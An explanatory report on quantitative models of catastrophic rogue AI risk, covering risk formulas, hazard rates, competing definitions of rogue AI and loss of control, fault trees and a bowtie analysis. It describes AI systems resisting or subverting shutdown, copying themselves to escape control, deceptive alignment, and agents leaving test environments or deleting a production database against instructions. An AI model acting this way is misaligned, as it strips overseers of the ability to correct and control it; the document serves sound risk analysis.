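# Quantitative models of catastrophic rogue AI risk, and how resilience affects the level of risk that can be accepted

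## Probability, severity and exposure: how risk is counted

A quantitative model of rogue AI risk estimates how likely an AI system is to act outside human control and cause a catastrophe, and how much harm would follow. A rogue AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, and resists or escapes correction. A catastrophe means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or a comparable loss. Governments and AI developers want these estimates because they have to decide how much risk to accept and what to spend on reducing it. Some of that spending can go on resilience, the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The models are therefore also relevant to whether a better prepared society could accept more frequent or more serious AI failures.

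*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and it is the usual explanation for why an AI system might go rogue without anyone intending it.

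### The event, the period and the safeguards

Interpreting a 10 percent risk estimate requires knowing which event it covers, over what period, and with what safeguards in place. Public statements rarely include all three. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as reported in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes this figure and two others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate specifies an event and a period, while Hinton's, as Axios reports it, specifies only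 the event. Amodei's has no period, and its event is too vague for anyone to check afterwards.

People in the field call such figures "p(doom)", and some of them dislike the term for this reason. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant objects that the term blurs together AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, which have quite different probabilities. According to another comment, about safeguards, the probability of doom if developers built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon and with present techniques could greatly overstate the danger, because developers will have different techniques by the time they build it. Somebody will still quote that probability as a forecast.

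### Probability and severity

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites almost the same wording in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity.

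*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a classic paper from nuclear engineering, defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with a description of what could go wrong (s), its probability (p) and the damage it would do (x). An analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

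Expected loss is the shortcut. It multiplies each scenario's probability by its damage and adds the products:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Multiplying probability by consequence gives one number in one unit, such as deaths or dollars per year, which a planner can compare with the cost of a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was a misleading definition of risk. They preferred "probability and consequence" to "probability times consequence", because multiplication can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value.

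Expected loss does not distinguish losses a society can recover from and losses it cannot. Suppose one technology reliably kills 8,000 people a year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. Both have an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. With the first, regulators can count the deaths, find the causes and reduce the number while society carries on. The second will most likely cause no deaths for centuries, but if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to learn from it. Expected loss also omits people who would have lived later, unless the analyst includes them in the loss. It remains useful for recoverable losses, but for irreversible ones the analyst has to show the most severe outcomes and their probabilities separately.

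For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the calculation into how often something sets off a dangerous sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm then results. Applied to rogue AI, this gives the basic risk equation:

expected loss per year = f × v × L

Here f is the number of incidents per year, where an incident is any event in which an AI system acts outside human control, whether or not serious harm follows. The escalation probability, v, is the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, and L is the loss if it does. (Harm from incidents that stop short of catastrophe has to be counted separately.) With invented figures of 20 incidents a year, an escalation probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of one million lives, catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.002 a year and the expected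 loss is 2,000 lives a year. Murray and colleagues give each factor a range and run the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges. This produces a spread of outcomes as well as an expected loss, and it supports claims such as an X percent probability of more than Y dollars of damage in a year, which is one point on Kaplan and Garrick's curve.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

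Researchers who study floods and earthquakes divide risk up differently, and they take more account of the society affected. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the United Nations disaster-reduction office's entry on the term, defines it as the loss a community could suffer over a given period, with a likelihood that depends on the hazard, on the community's exposure and vulnerability, and on its capacity to respond. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines exposure as the people, infrastructure and other assets located where the hazard can strike, and vulnerability as the conditions that make them more susceptible to its effects.

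Exposure to a rogue AI consists of the people, systems and infrastructure it could reach, mostly through networks. A hospital whose equipment connects to the internet is exposed to an AI agent that breaks into computers. If the staff can run the wards for a week on paper records, the hospital is less vulnerable than one that would have to turn patients away. The same AI system therefore poses different levels of risk to different societies. In the risk equation, lower exposure and vulnerability reduce v, L or both, but have little effect on f, which depends mainly on how developers build and supervise their systems.

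Kaplan and Garrick make a similar point by comparing two vessels. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They add that more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

### Hazard rates and how they add up

Statisticians use "hazard" in another sense, to mean the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. This hazard rate is well suited to describing a danger that persists, and analysts can use it to convert a monthly risk into a yearly one.

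If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, adding the monthly rates gives a risk of 12 percent for a year, which is nearly right, and 120 percent for ten years, which is impossible. Addition overstates the risk because it counts months after the catastrophe has happened. The correct method is to calculate the probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe and subtract it from one.

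To do this, divide the period into many short slices of length Δt. If the hazard rate during a slice is λ, the chance of getting through that slice is about 1 − λΔt. For a very short slice this is almost exactly exp(−λΔt), where exp is the exponential function. The world survives the period only if it survives every slice, so the chances multiply, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. Write H for the cumulative hazard, the sum of λΔt over all the slices. The chance of surviving the period is then exp(−H), and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

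P = 1 − exp(−H)

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how AI companies divide their computing power, uses the same step from survival to catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works through the one-year case: a hazard rate of 0.01 a month gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. If the rate stays constant for ten years, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent. The invented rate of 0.002 catastrophes a year from the previous example gives H = 0.02 over ten years, or a probability of about 2 percent.

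The formula can also be inverted to H = −ln(1 − P), which makes it possible to put figures for different periods on one scale. The last row below uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which Gan adopts as a benchmark. In this example, there is a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control during an 18-month "takeoff", in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

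| Statement | Period | Cumulative hazard H | Probability P | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | 1 year | 0.12 | 11% | 1% a month |
| 1 percent a month | 10 years | 1.20 | 70% | 1% a month |
| Hubinger, extinction | 10 years | over 0.105 | over 10% | over 0.09% a month |
| AI Futures Project, loss of control at full speed | 18 months | 1.39 | 75% | 7.7% a month |

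The conversion expresses all the figures over the same time period, but the last two rows still cover different outcomes, since extinction is not the same as irreversible loss of control.

The final column assumes that the danger stays constant, which few people expect of AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of compute growth and agreements to restrain AI, uses the same 75 percent but places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. The average rate is then about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 percent a month for the last three. An observer who measured the early rate correctly and assumed it would continue would estimate the chance of catastrophe in the last three months at about 7 percent, when it is about 65 percent in the model.

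*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes another hidden assumption explicit. The 75 percent includes only the hazard during the takeoff, on the assumption that the danger ends there, for example because a highly capable AI still under control helps to align its successors. If a hazard of 1 percent a month instead continued for the rest of the decade, the ten-year probability would be about 91 percent.

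### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "probability". One is frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of turbines that fail in a year. The other, for which they reserve the word, is a measure of how confident someone is. They explain the scale with a basket of 1,000 coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving a horse a 0.632 chance of winning means being exactly as confident that it will win as that a coupon drawn from the basket will be numbered 632 or lower. This comparison gives the number a clear meaning even though the race happens only once.

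Estimates for rogue AI are mostly of this second kind, because neither history nor design provides the usual frequencies. A car insurer can look up the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an existential catastrophe from AI has no reference class, being "an event like no other", though the essay concedes that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is perfect. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a new reactor from the failure rates of its parts, but as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that approach assumes that analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Developers of AI models cannot do this, because they fit billions of internal values to data and, as Touzet and colleagues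 put it, lack a complete blueprint of the logic that results. Murray and colleagues therefore ask specialists for their best judgement of each factor, along with a range.

People disagree about whether such numbers deserve any weight. Kaplan and Garrick would say that probability is meant for exactly those cases where data are lacking. The LessWrong discussion includes an opposing quote from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Numbers should come from numbers." A participant there adds that two people who each report an average of seven will assume they agree, even if their underlying data have nothing in common. Others reply that stating numbers forces people to be clear and exposes contradictions between their beliefs. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a degree of belief is worth using when its author also gives the reasoning and the range, but is worth little on its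 own.

A single calculation often uses both kinds of probability. Observers can count at least some incidents, so f has some basis in frequency. The escalation probability v has almost none, because no AI incident has yet become a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about a rate also affects the calculated probability. Suppose an assessor thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a month. The average is 1 percent a month, and the probability over one year is about 11 percent, as before. Over ten years it is about 45 percent, rather than the 70 percent that a known rate of 1 percent would give, because the assessor sees an even chance that there is no hazard. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the long-run probability whenever the rate is uncertain, and the error grows with the period.

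### Estimates and bounds

An estimate is somebody's best judgement of a quantity. An upper bound is a value that the quantity probably does not exceed, and it may be far above the true value. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk covers both by using a family of curves. An analyst can use these to state, for instance, 90 percent confidence that damage of a given size occurs no more often than a certain frequency. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a lower bound, so recording it as 10 percent would misreport it as an estimate.

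A record without catastrophes gives little more than an upper bound on the risk. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk from that source can be. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 0.3 a year. That record is consistent with a true rate of one catastrophe in ten years or one in ten thousand. Even this weak bound applies only to systems like those of the past ten years, and future AI agents will be more capable.

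Multiplying probabilities also widens the relative gap between upper bounds and best estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have gone wrong, has a best estimate of 10 percent and an upper bound of 30 percent. The product of the estimates is 1 in 1,000. The product of the bounds is 27 in 1,000, a deliberately cautious figure that nobody should quote as the likely risk. If an analyst uses estimates for some steps and bounds for others, the result is neither a best estimate nor an upper bound, and a reader cannot tell how cautious it is.

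## What counts as a rogue AI

Published definitions of "rogue AI" and "loss of control" differ on what has to happen, so the terms can cover anything from an unauthorised online purchase to human extinction. Anyone who estimates a probability for either has to choose a definition. "Rogue AI" describes a system, while "loss of control" describes a situation that one or more systems have caused. The two often occur together, but a rogue system may be easy for its operators to stop, and people may lose control of AI systems that have no hostile aims.

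### Definitions of a rogue system

*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans" and might endanger whole societies, the human species or the biosphere. The definition depends on what a system could do, so a system might meet it for years without hurting anyone. The probability that somebody builds a potentially rogue AI is therefore higher than the probability that one causes a disaster.

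Where a system's goals came from doesn't affect whether it counts as rogue. Bengio thinks the most likely rogue AIs are goal-directed, meaning they set goals and try to achieve them, but those goals can be steps towards something a human requested. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. Bengio also considers a "genocidal human" who builds an AI and orders it to destroy humanity, and that AI would be rogue even though it was following orders.

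Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the term more narrowly. They sort the sources of AI catastrophe by cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause, such as terrorists who use AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- AI races have an environmental cause, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to hand decisions to AI systems.
- Organizational risks have an accidental cause, such as poor safety practices at a developer.
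- Rogue AI has an internal cause, because the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

Under this scheme, helping a terrorist counts as malicious use, however much damage the AI model does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the categories interact. For instance, a company racing its competitors might spend too little on security, which would make it easier for malicious people to obtain its model. Adding up the probabilities for the four categories could therefore count some catastrophes twice.

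METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangerous abilities of AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Progress Report* (2026) for a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge". The agents need not do any damage, and people who discovered them might be able to shut them down immediately. METR considers a minimal rogue deployment already plausible inside AI companies.

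"Rogue replication" refers to AI systems that copy themselves to other computers and keep running there without permission. In the international report he chairs, Bengio and his colleagues call the underlying ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and define it as being able to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself. Replication can keep a rogue deployment going because shutting down one copy leaves the others running.

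### Definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems running outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report instead said "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a very expensive but recoverable failure would count, as it does under the 2026 wording.

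Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. The propensity can come from misalignment, or from a person who designs or instructs a system to undermine control. The opportunity depends on the importance of the systems the AI works with, and on what it can access and has permission to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot could not.

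Definitions in law and regulation are broader. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act covers cases in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this could already cover a coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, because its user could not reliably direct it. They doubt that the drafters intended this, since the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the EU market. On a plain reading, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers an AI system that does any one of several things, including behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or subverting shutdown mechanisms.

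The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, takes an intermediate position. Its *Q&A* (2026) counts a model as rogue only if it departs so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired outcomes. A single unauthorised action would not qualify if the operator could still step in, but the outcomes do not have to be catastrophic.

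Few writers define control, as Müller and Snell (2026) point out, and this may explain part of the disagreement. They base their own definition on the "setting and getting of goals". If control consists of both, people could lose it when AI systems stop delivering what people ask for, or when people no longer choose the goals, even if the systems deliver good results.

### Degrees of loss of control

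Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Twelve of these had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The researchers wanted to rank them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and they used economic damage as a stand-in for both. This led to three categories:

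- A **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The damage stays below about $1.4 billion, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. Its place on the scale, at $550 trillion, is only illustrative.

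Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded, and the other four are Strict and involve extinction. None is a Deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for the kinds of AI failure that have already happened. The evidence for this is weak, because people who write scenarios tend to choose disasters worth warning about and may leave out small failures.

The scale is also hard to use in a risk model, for two reasons. The researchers used one economic figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so the scale cannot distinguish a terrible but brief event from a mild but permanent one. And no single probability or loss figure could represent the Bounded category, because its upper limit is almost 400,000 times its lower limit and it can include both a costly cyberattack and an engineered pandemic.

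### Where the definitions disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue AI by the system's own goals, but other definitions don't refer to goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries. Under this method, people lose control when a system moves outside its safety constraints. A combination of AI components can be dangerous even if each one works exactly as its developers trained it. Leaving goals out makes incidents easier to count, because investigators can see what an agent did in a log but have to infer its goals. However, the count then includes both confused and hostile systems, which may behave very differently in future.

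Resistance to correction separates a rogue AI from an ordinary malfunction. A faulty system that stops on command can do damage only until somebody notices, but one that hides its actions, disables monitoring or copies itself can continue after that. The EU code, which Barrett and colleagues quote, lists resistance to goal modification as only one of several possible sources of risk, along with others such as deception and self-replication. A model that operators could not shut down for an ordinary technical reason might therefore also count as rogue under the code.

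The definitions also differ on whether harm must follow. The research organisation RAND includes "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" in its definition of loss of control, while METR's definition of rogue deployment doesn't require any consequences. According to Barrett and colleagues, the more common view is that loss of control is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Others consider it a psychological harm in itself. The common view fits the basic risk equation better, because the equation accounts for harm separately, through the escalation probability v and the loss L. If analysts count only harmful events as incidents, they include part of v in the frequency f.

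Only some definitions include irreversibility, which can apply to the loss of control or to the harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish between stopping an AI system from taking further damaging actions and interrupting a harmful process it has already started. If an AI released a dangerous virus, operators might regain control within the hour by shutting the AI down, but the pandemic would continue and the deaths would be permanent.

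The most practical definition of a rogue AI for a quantitative model leaves out both harm and irreversibility, so that analysts can estimate separately how often such a system appears, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and whether people could recover. The working definition already leaves them out. It requires only that a system pursue unintended ends outside its developers' and operators' control and resist or escape correction. Those ends can be unwanted steps towards an assigned task, as in Bengio's climate example.

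### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 definition from Bengio and colleagues and distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Governments need a plan for regaining control in the costly cases, but they can only try to prevent the impossible ones, since no response would work. If control cannot be regained, the result is not necessarily extinction or even a catastrophe. Humanity might survive in a marginal position, but it would stay there indefinitely.

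The boundary between the two depends on society as well as on the AI system. Gruetzemacher argues that better security engineering, such as a physical shutdown mechanism under human control, could turn some impossible recoveries into extremely costly ones. If preparations made recovery cheap, the same behaviour would no longer count as loss of control. A better prepared society could report fewer losses of control even if its AI systems misbehaved just as often. Analysts therefore need to count incidents of misbehaviour as well as losses of control to measure the effect of resilience.

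Among the extremely costly scenarios, Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In the adversarial kind, an advanced AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. In the accidental kind, control breaks down through systemic or structural factors, such as long dependence on AI or agents interacting too fast for human oversight. The two call for different responses because an adversary adapts to whatever people do to stop it, while an accident ends once people break the links between the systems involved.

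Adversarial scenarios vary in how capable the system is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure:

- A **nuisance rogue** resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain.
- An **ARA swarm** (for autonomous replication and adaptation) consists of many fairly simple agents that are hard to eradicate because they copy themselves so widely.
- A **self-exfiltration window** is the short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify.
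- A **rogue AI** is both capable and deeply embedded, and actively resists control.

Accidental scenarios vary in how embedded the systems are and how quickly events unfold:

- In **sub-LOC**, oversight has weakened, but people have a straightforward way to restore full control.
- A **cascade event** is a rapid chain of failures or feedback between AI systems, similar to a flash crash in a financial market.
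- **Slow capture** is a gradual loss of control through dependence on AI, as people lose skills and oversight erodes.
- **Emergent autonomous dynamics** combine speed with deep dependence. They can look like a deliberate attack, although no system intends one.

Gruetzemacher thus uses "rogue AI" only for the worst adversarial case, which is much narrower than most uses of the term. The list includes cases that don't fit its initial definition, since people can easily recover from sub-LOC and a nuisance rogue poses no serious containment problem.

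The escalation probability, v, also depends on whether an incident is an accident or involves an adversarial AI system. In an accident, the chance that a safeguard fails does not depend on the system's aims, so engineers can learn something about it from past failures and tests. An adversarial system may look for the weakest safeguard and wait until it is most likely to fail, in which case a failure rate measured in accidents would understate v for adversarial incidents.

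### Five test cases

The table below applies four sets of terms to five cases. Under Bengio's 2023 definition, the system in all five would be potentially rogue if it could cause catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity.

| Case | Hendrycks and colleagues: rogue AI? | Bengio and colleagues: loss of control? | METR: rogue deployment? | Gruetzemacher: closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a test environment to finish its task | Borderline | Not if operators can stop it cheaply | Yes, while nobody knows | Nuisance rogue or sub-LOC |
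| An AI does what a criminal tells it | No, malicious use | Not while the criminal controls it | No | None |
| A stolen model copies itself | Yes, if it pursues its own goals | Yes, if removing the copies is extremely costly | Yes, if copies run unnoticed | ARA swarm or self-exfiltration window |
| Trading agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene | No | Only if recovery is extremely costly | No | Cascade event |
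| Society slowly becomes dependent on AI and cannot reverse it | Only if the AI systems later pursue unintended goals | Fits the wording, but "passive" | No | Slow capture |

The agent in the test environment pursues a goal its operators intended, but by means they did not intend. Journalists readily call this going rogue, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, about a UK safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The escape is an incident in any case, but the agent is a rogue AI only if it also resists control, for example by concealing what it did or restarting itself. If it stops when told to, the problem is a failure of containment.

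Whether the criminal's AI counts as rogue depends on whose control matters. The developer has lost control of it, but the criminal has not, so it is not outside "anyone's" control. It would be if the criminal ordered it to make itself impossible to stop and it succeeded. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow for loss of control that begins with a human instruction.

A stolen model is a case of malicious use while the thief controls it, but the category changes once copies are running on computers the thief cannot reach, because nobody controls those copies. Copying does not show that the model has goals of its own, since ordinary computer worms also copy themselves. But a large number of copies could make regaining control extremely difficult, whatever the reason for the copying.

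The trading agents may all be doing what their owners want. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that when harm comes from interactions between agents, investigators may be unable to trace it to any single agent. A count of rogue systems would miss this case. If an exchange can halt trading and restore normal operations within an hour, the event also does not meet the 2026 definition of loss of control, even though nobody could intervene for a few minutes.

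Slow dependence on AI is the hardest case to classify. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control, but concentrate on active scenarios, in which AI systems undermine control themselves. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Slow dependence fits Gruetzemacher's category of slow capture while people could still recover at great cost, but once nobody can reverse it, it belongs with the scenarios in which recovery is impossible. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain, and warn that people may struggle to identify when they lost control. That makes it hard to use hazard rates, which need an event with a definite date. A model of slow dependence would need to track a gradual change or choose a somewhat arbitrary point at which control counts as lost.

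### How the definition changes the probability

The choice of definition can change an estimate more than any disagreement about AI itself. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 20 incidents occur each year and 1 in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. Suppose also that 1 in 100 causes more than $1.4 billion of damage, and 1 in 100,000 ends in an irreversible takeover. With constant rates, the formula P = 1 − exp(−H) gives these probabilities of at least one event:

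| Event that somebody might call "loss of control" | Rate per year | Probability in 1 year | Probability in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Damage above $1.4 billion | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |
| Catastrophe | 0.002 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Irreversible takeover | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Two forecasters could accept all of these assumptions and still give probabilities of 86 percent and 0.2 percent for loss of control in the next ten years. The rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100,000, but the one-year probabilities differ by a factor of about 5,000 because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

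A broad definition can also make an official estimate useless. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss of control. If a single agent acting beyond its intended scope counts as loss of control, the correct estimate for any year is close to 100 percent, whether the danger of a takeover is rising or falling.

Mixing definitions within one calculation causes errors that are harder to spot. In the example, an analyst can calculate the rate of 0.002 catastrophes a year in two ways. The first multiplies all 20 incidents a year by an escalation probability of 1 in 10,000. The second multiplies the 0.2 incidents a year that cause more than $1.4 billion of damage by a probability of 1 in 100, assuming every catastrophe passes that threshold. Combining the 20 incidents from one source with the 1 in 100 from another gives 0.2 catastrophes a year,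 which is 100 times too high. Combining 0.2 incidents with 1 in 10,000 gives a rate 100 times too low.

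## Estimating likelihood by breaking the event into steps

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, but analysts can break a potential catastrophe into smaller events, estimate the likelihood of each and combine the estimates. The result depends heavily on which events they include and on whether those events tend to happen together.

### Fault trees, event trees and bowties

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Logic gates join the causes. Under an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier causes have already occurred. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability of the outcome is

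P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an AI agent can escape from a test environment if the environment has a flaw (10 percent) and the monitoring system then misses the attempt (20 percent). That route has a probability of 2 percent. If the agent also has a 1 percent chance of escaping by persuading an employee to help, the OR gate gives a total probability of just under 3 percent.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as an AI agent's escape. Operators either notice the escape within an hour or they don't. If they don't, the agent either copies itself elsewhere or stays where it is. Each route through the branches ends in an outcome, and the probability of that outcome is the product of the probabilities along the route.

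A bowtie diagram joins the fault tree on the left to the event tree on the right, with the top event in the middle. Preventive barriers, or safeguards, on the left make the top event less likely, while mitigative barriers on the right limit what follows. Each barrier has a failure probability, the chance that it does not work when needed. In the basic risk equation, the left side determines the frequency of incidents f, and the right side determines the escalation probability v and the loss L. Most measures that make society more resilient are barriers on the right.

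Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of fault and event trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's probability estimates, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such minor events. A tree can therefore help identify the important risks even when its probability estimates are poor.

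### ASI-PATH and Carlsmith's six premises

An early fault tree for AI contained no probabilities at all. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a scenario in which people build a "seed" AI, which produces successively more intelligent AIs until one gains a decisive advantage over humanity. Their model, ASI-PATH, requires six conditions to hold together:

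- It is possible to reach superintelligence through this kind of self-improvement.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum treated each condition only as true or false, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. The tree still shows where people could intervene, since preventing any one condition prevents the catastrophe. For example, review boards might steer researchers away from building a seed AI, and limits on an AI's access to the outside world might make containment succeed. The catastrophe in the model is narrower than loss of control, because Barrett and Baum assumed that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is not a catastrophe until it uses that advantage to cause one.

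The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a similar chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from systems that have advanced capabilities, can make plans and understand their strategic situation, which he called APS systems. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

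| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact | 65% | 14% |
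| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist about uncertainty in such forecasts, found no published account of which premises had changed. They need not have changed much, since raising only premises 3 and 5, from 40 to 56 percent each, would roughly double the estimate.

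The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to assign probabilities to the same six premises. The resulting estimates had a median of about 9 percent and varied widely, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown itself. One difficulty is that the steps suit some scenarios better than others. Carlsmith uses a trillion dollars of damage as an example of high impact in premise 4. Participants in a later workshop found that this fitted poorly with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain resources legally or through manipulation and do little visible damage beforehand.

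### A bowtie for loss of control

A study posted in June 2026 applied a full bowtie to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It lists six threats, gives each a probability, and multiplies that by the probabilities that the barriers in its way fail. The table shows the most likely values from the study's appendix and the result for each path.

| Threat | Chance of threat | Chance that each barrier fails | Path probability |
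|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, computing limits 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment 45% | 2.7% |
| Lock-in of the AI's values | 12% | Oversight 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment 45% | 1.5% |
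| Subverted shutdown | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves well in order to hide different goals. The study gives this a 20 percent chance. The first barrier is corrigibility training, which teaches a system to accept correction, the second is the set of methods for inspecting and monitoring it, and the third is alignment techniques that continue to work on stronger systems. The path probability is

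0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

With each input at its most likely value, the six paths add up to about 12.4 percent. The study gives each input a range around that value and runs the calculation 1,000 times with random draws. Several ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it, which raises the average to about 12.9 percent by direct calculation. The published median is 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The arithmetic therefore holds up, but the assumptions are harder to defend.

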